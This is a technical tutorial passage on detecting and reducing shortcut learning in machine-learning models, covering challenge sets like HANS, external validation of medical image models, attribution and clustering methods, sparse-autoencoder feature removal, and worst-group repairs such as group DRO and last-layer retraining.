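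|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| RoBERTa | Over 97% | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 96–100% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49–58% | 96.2% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 78–89% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4 | 96–97% | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |

Mistral 7B's row shows why both kinds of example matter. It scores nearly as high as GPT-4 where the rules fail, but it gets only about half of the easy entailments right, so its high score may just reflect a bias against answering "entailment".

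The prompt also affects the result. When Yuan and colleagues put three solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score on cases where the constituent rule fails rose from 80% to 92%, while Llama 2 70B's fell from 34.9% to 1.6%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step instead raised its score on those cases to 94%, but lowered its score on cases where the subsequence rule fails from 73.5% to 61.3%.

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, found something similar when they asked models to turn statements into questions. Every example in the prompt fitted two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different answers for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks". Step-by-step reasoning tended to help on sentences where the rules agree, but not on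 those where they differ. Model size did not explain performance on the second kind, but models trained on more code generally did better.

These language models are now several generations old. A newer model might score higher on HANS because it interprets the sentences correctly or because its training data included them, as HANS has been public since 2019. A developer can reduce the risk of testing on training data by writing new templates for the same three rules.

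### Run the model in another hospital

To build a challenge set or edit inputs, researchers must first suspect a particular shortcut. Running the model on data from a new place can reveal a problem even when they have no specific shortcut in mind. In medicine, this is called *external validation*, and researchers do it by testing the finished model, without retraining it, on data from a hospital that contributed nothing to its training data.

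In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested pneumonia-detection networks on X-rays from three American hospital systems. In most comparisons, the networks did worse on X-rays from an outside hospital than on held-out X-rays from their training hospitals. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Since pneumonia was much more common in one system than in another, a network trained on both could improve its score by recognising the hospital system.

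An invented case shows how much this can inflate a pooled result. Take again two hospitals of equal size, where 80% and 20% of patients are ill. A model gives everyone at the first hospital the same high score and everyone at the second the same low one. On the pooled patients its AUC, counting tied scores as half, is

0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

Within each hospital, the model's AUC is 0.50, the same as guessing, so researchers who test on several sites should calculate the AUC separately for each.

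DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a more extreme case in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. Early in the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so a network could predict the label by recognising the collection. Networks trained on such data were nearly perfect on held-out images and far less accurate on images from other hospitals.

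Pathology models, which examine images of stained tissue, have the same problem. Laboratories differ in how they stain and scan their slides. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models Are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined large pretrained models that developers use as a starting point for cancer classifiers. All the models they tested strongly encoded the medical centre that a slide came from. When the models got the type of cancer wrong, they tended to confuse the slide with slides of other cancers from the same centre. A classifier built on such a model won't necessarily use the information about the centre, but the pattern of mistakes suggests that some do.

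### What a drop in accuracy can mean

A model may do worse at a new hospital because its shortcut stopped working, because the patients there are harder to diagnose, or because the doctors there label the same images differently. A single score from the new hospital isn't enough to tell which of these caused the drop.

Suppose a pneumonia model is right 92% of the time at its home hospital and 78% of the time at a new one. Some of the drop may come from the two hospitals labelling X-rays differently. To check this, the home hospital's radiologists can relabel a random sample of the new hospital's X-rays by their own criteria, without seeing the original labels. If the model's accuracy against these labels is 82%, different labelling explains 4 of the 14 percentage points.

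The new hospital also has a harder mix of cases. At home, 25% of cases are faint, and the model classifies 96% of clear cases and 80% of faint ones correctly. At the new hospital, half are faint. If the model did as well on each kind there as it does at home, it would score 0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 80 = 88%. The harder mix explains another 4 points of the drop and leaves 6 unexplained.

To test whether the portable-machine marker explains the remaining drop, the developer can sort the relabelled X-rays by whether marker and diagnosis agree as they usually do at the home hospital. Suppose they agree in two thirds of cases, where the model scores 88%, and disagree in the rest, where it scores 70%, which together give the observed 82%. If faint cases are equally common in both groups, the missing 6 points all come from X-rays on which the marker points to the wrong diagnosis. The counterfactual test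 can then confirm that the marker is the cause, since erasing it should raise accuracy in the second group. If accuracy is equally low in both groups, the cause is probably something else, such as a worse scanner.

Often nobody has recorded how difficult each case is. The developer can then compare the model with people on the same cases, as McCoy and colleagues did for HANS, or train a new model on the new hospital's data to see what accuracy is possible there. Liu and colleagues trained separate models to detect Alzheimer's disease from different sets of recordings. The model trained on the original Pitt corpus scored 97.2%, while those trained on three other sets scored 78% to 81%. A score so far above the usual level for a task is a reason to look for a shortcut even before an external test.

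Some tests vary difficulty and the cue separately. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) measures whether language models understand nested clauses or guess from what is plausible. Deeper nesting makes a sentence harder, and an implausible event makes guessing fail. Without extended reasoning, Claude correctly answered 18.0% of the hardest questions about deeply nested plausible sentences and 15.6% of those about implausible ones. The small gap suggests that difficulty caused most of the errors. With extended reasoning, the scores rose to 58.8% and 60.8%.

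### A pass at one site

A shortcut can also work in a new place. Most hospitals take portable machines to their sickest patients, so a model that relies on the portable marker may pass an external test at nearly all of them. It would fail at a hospital that uses portable machines for every patient. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good performance at a new hospital doesn't prove a model is relying on signs of the disease.

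Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT models on MultiNLI. The models averaged 80.1% on SNLI, not far below the 84% that BERT typically gets on MultiNLI, but 52.4% on HANS. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both MultiNLI and SNLI, and probably left many of the same cues in both.

When choosing a test site, how it differs from the training site matters more than how far away it is. The most useful site for testing a suspected cue is one where the cue is equally common among ill and healthy patients, or where its link to the diagnosis is reversed. Heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer, may help identify which cue to test for.

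Without a suspect, the only protection is a larger number of sites. Suppose researchers choose k hospitals at random and the model passes at all of them. With 95% confidence, the share of hospitals where it would fail is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

This limit is 95% for one hospital, so passing there is almost no evidence about the others. It falls to 45% for five hospitals, 26% for ten and 14% for twenty. The limit assumes that the hospitals are a random sample, but researchers usually test at hospitals willing to share data, which may resemble one another more. It also assumes that conditions stay the same, so a hospital that buys a new scanner or changes who gets a portable X-ray needs to repeat the test.

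## Using explanations and internal features to find unknown shortcuts

Counterfactual tests and challenge sets require developers to suspect a particular cue already, and a drop in accuracy at a new hospital doesn't identify one. Developers who have no cue in mind can look for one by working out which parts of the input, or which internal signals, the model's answers depend on.

### How attribution maps work

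An *attribution map* gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. For a photograph, developers usually display the scores as a heatmap. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) divides the methods for computing these scores into two families. Perturbation methods cover part of the image, measure how much the output changes, and repeat this for other parts. Backpropagation methods start from the output and work backwards through the network, so they need access to its weights.

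Different methods can give different answers for the same model. After 50 training steps, the two-weight model described earlier had a core weight of 0.67 and a cue weight of 0.79. In a majority example the core feature is 1 and the cue is 3, so the score is

0.67 × 1 + 0.79 × 3 = 3.04

A gradient map shows how much the score changes per unit of each feature, but not how large each feature is. It therefore makes the core (0.67) and the cue (0.79) look about equally important. A map of contributions accounts for size and gives 0.67 for the core and 2.37 for the cue, so the cue supplies 78% of the score. Setting the cue to zero lowers the score by the same 2.37.

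*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) extends the idea of contributions to networks with many layers. It begins with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is how much unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 1 and 2, the inputs receive relevances of 2 and 4. Repeating this down to the pixels gives a map whose scores add up to the output.

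Li and colleagues compared common explanation methods on several measures of quality, and no method was best on all of them. Quality is also hard to measure, because covering pixels can have the same side effects as erasing a marker from an X-ray.

### The tag on horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied LRP to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a pretrained deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy on the test set.

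In the maps for some horse pictures, the deep network's scores were concentrated on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were in the lower left corner, on a small tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the organisers collected the images automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. Neither the organisers nor the entrants noticed this for years.

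Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" answer but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much better evidence than the heatmap because they show that both removing and adding the tag affect the classifier's answer.

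### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Reading maps one at a time works for a common cue. If a tag is in 20% of the pictures, a random sample of ten will include at least one tagged picture 89% of the time. For a cue in 1% of the pictures, a reader would need about 300 maps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and might still not notice it.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, sorts the maps before anyone reads them:

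1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size and shape.
3. Group similar maps by *spectral clustering*, which treats the maps as a network of linked points and looks for parts with few links between them.
4. Check the eigenvalues from this calculation for a sudden jump. In the usual form, four completely separate groups give four eigenvalues of zero, so a series such as 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.40 suggests four groups.
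5. Inspect some pictures and maps from each group, and decide whether the model is using something it shouldn't.

The method groups maps and not pictures because a model may classify two similar pictures for different reasons.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps for horse pictures. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the remaining two it was on the tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because resizing the maps moves it to a different place in each format. This suggests a weakness of the method, since a cue whose position varies between pictures may not form a group at all.

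SpRAy also exposed a fault in the deep network, which had looked sound on horses. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs to make them square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this, which is the best evidence that the clustering can find problems that manual inspection misses.

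An unusual map doesn't always indicate a fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied networks that play Atari games. In Breakout, relevance moved towards the corners of the screen as the network learned to dig tunnels through the wall, a strategy good human players also use. In Pinball, the maps stopped highlighting the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the table repeatedly so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch. This is a rational strategy in the program, but a real machine would tilt after a few strong nudges.

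Developers can also use the groups as substitute labels when they retrain a model without knowing which examples contain the cue.

### Turning explanations of sounds into named concepts

Heatmaps of sound are hard to read, and someone has to name the patterns that recur in them. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, automated this. They divided each recording into 100-millisecond segments, silenced different combinations of segments, and recorded the classifier's output each time. They then trained a simpler model to predict those outputs from which segments were silenced, and used it to give each segment an importance score. They kept the most important 10% of the audio and silenced the rest.

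Six audio-language models then described what remained. For each model, a text model read the descriptions of 30 recordings per class and proposed five concepts that recurred in that class but not in others. A concept was kept if it was proposed for at least three of the six models.

To test the method, the researchers planted five correlations in real recordings. In one dataset, for example, every applause recording also contained laughter, and no recording of another class did. They considered a shortcut learned if the classifier's score fell significantly when the target recordings lacked the accompanying sound. The score is the average of the recall for the target class and the recall for everything else. Only the target recordings differed between the two tests, so recall for the target class fell by twice as much as the score.

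| Target and planted sound | Fall in target recall without the planted sound | Shortcut learned | Concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 15 points | Yes | "Laughter" (5 of 6 models) |
| Bird, wind | 35 points | Yes | "Continuous Sound" (3 of 6) |
| Car, male speech | 26 points | Yes | "Male Speech" (5 of 6) |
| Liquid, female speech | 54 points | Yes | "Speaking" (4 of 6) |
| Dog, clock | None | No | No clock concept |

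The method clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts. It labeled the fourth, wind, as "Continuous Sound", which is too vague to identify it, though someone who listened to the recordings might work it out. One of the six models did identify wind, but the vote removed its answer.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms. This is encouraging, particularly for the dog recordings, where a method that only searched the data for correlations would have flagged the clock. But only six models were free of the planted shortcuts (the one for dogs and five trained on clean data), so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. The count also includes only false alarms about the planted sounds. The clean model for applause produced the concepts "Beep" and "Explosion", which an auditor who didn't know what to expect might have investigated. The beeps were probably music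 that the silencing had cut short, and the explosion was the applause itself.

### Finding and switching off internal features

A developer can also look for a shortcut in the signals inside the model. Single neurons are a poor place to start, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the model's internal state x as a sum of a few simpler signals:

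x = Σ fᵢ(x) × vᵢ + b + error

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that signal is present. Researchers also call these signals *features*, although they are inside the model rather than in the input. There are many more directions than the state has dimensions, but only a few are active at once, which tends to make each one easier to interpret.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to repair a classifier that decides from a short biography whether someone is a professor or a nurse. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so no example contradicted the shortcut. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

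1. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each internal feature were zero, and keep the features with a large effect.
2. Look at texts in which each of these features is most active, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still off.

The classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, relied on 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated words. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on two larger models from the Gemma 2 family. The gender column below shows how often the classifier's answer matched the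 person's gender, where 50% means it did not rely on gender. The last three columns show worst-group accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession, Pythia-70M | Gender, Pythia-70M | Worst group, Pythia-70M | Worst group, Gemma 2B | Worst group, Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| Features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| Switched off and retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
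| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 91.7% | 90.5% |

The repaired classifiers did about as well as ones trained on balanced data, even though they were retrained on the original data, in which gender still predicted every label. They could have relearned the shortcut from any gender features left on, but evidently didn't.

Retraining mattered much more for the larger models. In Gemma 2B, switching off the features reduced the match with gender to 51.6%, but profession accuracy reached only 72.8%, so the edit had probably also removed useful information.

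Simpler methods came close in Yin and colleagues' experiment. A concept bottleneck, which makes the classifier use scores for a set of concepts, reached 86.8% accuracy on the worst group with Gemma 2B and 91.5% with Gemma 9B. Their own method, which ranks features by sparse regression and needs no interventions, reached 92.9% and 91.5% after retraining. Before retraining, it took 107 seconds on the 9B model, compared with 908 for SHIFT. Neither time includes the hours a person spends interpreting features.

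The autoencoders also miss part of the model's state. In Marks and colleagues' experiments, this missing part, called the error term, accounted for 1–15% of the variance, and nobody can inspect a cue hidden there. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes specialised autoencoders meant to capture rarer concepts. Using them in SHIFT raised profession accuracy by a further 1.7%, partly because they reconstructed some of what had been in the error term.

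Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing them in advance. The experiment is weaker evidence that SHIFT works without this knowledge than that it can remove a known signal. The people who judged the 67 features had designed the dataset and knew that gender was the planted cue, and Yin and colleagues looked specifically for gender features. A developer who doesn't know which cue to look for might overlook a less obvious feature, or switch off one that the task needs.

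### Whether explanations help someone who doesn't know the cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class in each of three image datasets: hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images it had placed in other classes moved more than 85% of them into the cue's class, and as normal if no planted cue moved more than 10%.

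They tested three types of explanation: attribution maps; TCAV, which measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept that the user supplies; and a ranking of the training images that most influenced an answer.

When an image contained a visible cue that the model used, most maps highlighted the cue. The maps were much less reliable for the blurred background, and they also highlighted cues that the model didn't use. The researchers scored how closely each map resembled an ideal map with all its relevance on the tag, where a score is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For dog photographs with a tag, the average score ranged across methods from 0.71 to 0.88 for faulty models and from 0.73 to 0.81 for normal ones. With the plain gradient method, the normal models scored higher.

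To imitate a user who doesn't know the cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and normal models on images without it. They concluded that the maps would not alert the user. The scores alone don't establish this, because for three of the four methods on hand X-rays, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which they classify as weak. The maps therefore did differ, but a user usually has only one model to look at, so the difference would be little help.

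They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Only some had been told about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: faulty model | Told: normal model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
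| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had been told about the cues and used TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint. This is a serious weakness of explanations as a safeguard. Still, among people who had not been told, heatmaps and TCAV lowered the faulty model's rating by a point compared with no explanation, so they reduced people's confidence in the model but did not lead them to reject it.

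In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In an artificial example, the score meant to imitate an unknown cue was 0.991 for ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for random noise. They proposed replacing the human reader with a classifier that takes one explanation and predicts whether the model behind it uses a shortcut. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 140 of these models and tested it on the other 60.

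The heatmaps contain information about the shortcut. With them, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and 99% to 100% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second dataset, it did almost as well with images that had no cue and came from unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing wrong in the heatmap.

The reply doesn't show that explanations would help the user Adebayo and colleagues had in mind. The classifier learned from 70 models known to use a particular cue, and a developer who could produce those models would already know what to test for. The reply also doesn't change the results with human readers.

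The horse tag is easier to reconcile with the criticism because Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at pictures that contained the tag, and it was visible and always near a corner. Explanations are most likely to reveal an unknown cue under those conditions. Developers should therefore compute them on the training data, or on held-out data from the same source, because a cleaner set may not contain the cue.

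### Confirming what an explanation suggests

An explanation proposes a cue, and an intervention on the input confirms it. Suppose that one in five models uses a visible tag, and that maps highlight the tag for 90% of the models that use it and half of those that don't. The share of highlighted tags that are real shortcuts is then

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 31%

Before editing any inputs, the developer should write the suspicion down as a testable claim, such as "the tag makes the model answer horse". The counterfactual test is then to remove the tag from horse pictures and add it to other pictures. For the applause classifier, the developer would add laughter to recordings of dogs and cars. For the biographies, the developer would swap names and pronouns but leave the career unchanged, which doesn't require a balanced dataset. If the model's answers barely change, the developer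 should stop suspecting the cue, even if it stood out on the map.

Failing to find a shortcut doesn't justify skipping tests at new sites. A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect the model's output, so it can't show whether the model uses the shape of a beak or its colour, and it may not reveal that the model relies on a blurred background.

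## Measuring and reducing reliance on a known shortcut

Once a counterfactual test has confirmed that a model relies on a cue, the developer has to measure the harm the shortcut does and then reduce it. Both tasks usually begin with sorting the examples into *groups*, each containing all the examples that share a label and a value of the cue. If a classifier of landbirds and waterbirds relies on whether the background is land or water, its examples fall into four groups.

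### Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds benchmark to study this case. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes and oceans. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird is on its usual background.

| Group | Training images | Share of the data | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
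|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

(Some later papers print these counts with the two kinds of bird swapped, but Sagawa and colleagues state that waterbirds on land are the smallest group.)

A rule that uses only the background correctly classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 images (95%) but misclassifies every image in the two minority groups. These groups barely affect average accuracy. If a model improved from 60% to 90% on waterbirds on land, its average would rise by 0.35 percentage points. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is 0% for the background rule.

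The worst-group score needs enough test examples in every group. A random tenth of the Waterbirds training data would contain about six waterbirds on land, so one mistake would change that group's accuracy by about 17 points. Noise also lowers the worst-group score on average, because the score is the lowest of several estimates. A model that is truly 90% accurate on all four groups, tested on 50 images from each, will on average get a worst-group score of about 85.5%.

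Sagawa and colleagues avoided a shortage of minority examples by splitting each kind of bird equally between land and water backgrounds in the validation set (used to choose settings) and the test set. To calculate average accuracy, they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. Most developers can't create minority examples this way and have to collect them.

### Balance the groups

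The simplest fix is to give every group the same influence on training. *Subsampling* keeps the whole of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group. On Waterbirds, that leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images and discards 95% of the data. *Reweighting* keeps all the data and draws from each group equally often, so each image of a waterbird on land appears about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land. With either method, the background-only rule scores 50% on the training data. Balancing only the labels doesn't lower its score to 50%, because 95% of each kind of bird would still be on its usual background.

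Subsampling and reweighting can have different results when a network is large enough to fit every training image. In the two-weight model described earlier, a few majority examples with a faint core feature gave the cue a permanent weight, which copying minority examples didn't remove. Reweighting keeps those majority examples, whereas subsampling will probably discard most of them and so remove the need for the cue. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves for a linear classifier that discarding data to equalise the groups can reduce the worst group's error when extreme examples are common enough.

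Experiments with neural networks fit this explanation. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared reweighting and subsampling on four benchmarks in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. When they ruled out early stopping and strong penalties on large weights, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 1.5 points for subsampling.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

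Balancing sets a group's influence by its size, but some groups are harder to learn than others of the same size. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) sets it by how badly the model is doing on the group. Where ordinary training minimises the average error, group DRO looks for the model f that minimises the largest group error:

min over f of max over g of (1/n_g) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

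Here n_g is the number of examples in group g, and the sum covers only those examples. If this quantity is low, the model's error is low on any mixture of the groups, because the average over a mixture can't exceed the largest group error.

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and alternates between two updates. It first increases the weights of groups with a high current error L_g:

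q_g ← q_g × e^(η × L_g), then divide every weight by their sum

where η is a step size. The network then takes an ordinary training step in which each group's error counts in proportion to its weight.

Suppose all four weights start at 25%, η is 0.1, and the errors are 0.1 for landbirds on land, 1.0 for landbirds on water, 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.2 for waterbirds on water. One update raises the weight of waterbirds on land to 28%, and ten would raise it to 59% if the errors stayed the same. In practice the network improves on that group, and the group's weight stops growing once its error has fallen to about the weighted average of all four errors. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which trained on whichever group was worst at each step, was unstable in some settings.

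For models with a convex loss, some fixed set of group weights provably gives the same solution as group DRO. But finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first, and for neural networks they may not exist.

### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

A large network can get nearly every training example right, partly by memorising the minority. Training error is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues observed this on CelebA's blond-hair task, where the smallest group is 1,387 blond men among 162,770 pictures. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both reached almost 100% accuracy on every training group but 41.1% on the worst test group.

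*Regularisation* is any technique that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds: a penalty on large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual, and early stopping, which for the image networks meant a single pass through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test sets.

| Setting | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ordinary | MultiNLI, group DRO |
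|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse on the image datasets. When a network can't fit everything, its fit suffers first on the smallest groups, because they hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO prevents this by minimising the loss on the worst-performing group. It gained 17 points on Waterbirds even with standard settings, so that dataset is a partial exception to the claim that group DRO fails without strong regularisation.

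The differences within the last two rows exaggerate the benefit, because those settings harm ordinary training. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method's settings, ordinary training scored 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI, while group DRO scored 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%, gains of about 28, 41 and 11 points. Reweighting came close to group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0%) and CelebA (83.3%) but scored only 64.8% on MultiNLI, below ordinary training.

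Even a regularised network does worse on new examples from small groups than its training error suggests. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's error before comparing groups, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, the best value they found for Waterbirds, the adjustment adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. It raised worst-group accuracy with the strong penalty from 84.6% to 90.5%.

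The method also helped when the group labels were imperfect. One test on CelebA replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant labels, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. A developer who can record only a rough proxy for the cue may still get most of the benefit.

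### Retrain only the last layer

Most neural network classifiers compute a set of internal features and then combine them in a last layer that works like logistic regression. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose to repair only that layer:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
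3. Take a small set of examples that the network has not trained on, and subsample it so that all groups are the same size.
4. Train a new last layer on these examples, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.

They repeat the last two steps with ten random subsets and average the resulting weights. The procedure works for the same reason that balanced data would repair the two-weight model. If the cue agrees with the label only half the time, it doesn't help predict the label, and training gives it no weight.

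This can succeed only if the frozen part of the network already computes the core feature. To check whether it does, Kirichenko and colleagues tested ordinary networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Another, trained without any minority examples, scored 38.4% on the normal images and 94% on the grey ones. These networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in the final answer.

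The networks had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds, so they may have learned some bird features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures that stack an easy digit, the cue, on top of a harder image, the core feature. When the cue matched the label in 95% or 99% of examples, a new last layer could recover the core feature almost as well as a network trained on the harder image alone. When the match was perfect, this still worked fairly well if the harder image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. Shah and colleagues had found that networks trained on pictures with a car or truck ignored the vehicle. The two results are compatible, since a network's internal state can contain a feature that doesn't affect its answers.

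Retraining one layer can't create a feature that the network lacks. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network classify objects by shape instead of texture. They tested it on images where the two conflict. Retraining one layer on altered images raised the share of answers that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the same altered images raised it to 81.4%.

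Later tests showed other limits. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to the spurious correlation. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), it scores 89.7% on the worst group of ordinary Waterbirds and 48.2% on a version with a perfect correlation. The grey-background test suggests that networks trained on such data can still recognise birds, so the low score may be due to a lack of suitable examples for retraining the last layer.

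### When to use which repair

Kirichenko and colleagues collected results for all three repairs. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy and then, where available, average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Subsampling | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 89.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 85.6% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
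| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 68.9% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | – | 69.9% / 88.9% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

Part of last-layer retraining's score here reflects better data rather than the method itself, because it trains on the balanced validation set, which the other two methods use only to choose settings. If waterbirds are as common in that set as in the training data, it contains about 140 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues reply, sensibly, that a developer who has such examples should train on them.

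The size of every gain also depends on how carefully the researchers tuned ordinary training. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Ordinary training then reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with the 63.7% and 47.8% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. Group DRO's lead over it shrank to 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on CelebA. The table shows averages from Idrissi and colleagues over the same four benchmarks.

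| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Change if chosen by average accuracy | Change with weak regularisation | Minutes per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | −15.6 | −9.4 | 39 |
| Reweighting | 78.4% | −17.2 | −12.0 | 33 |
| Subsampling | 78.8% | −10.4 | −1.5 | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | −14.9 | −10.3 | 39 |

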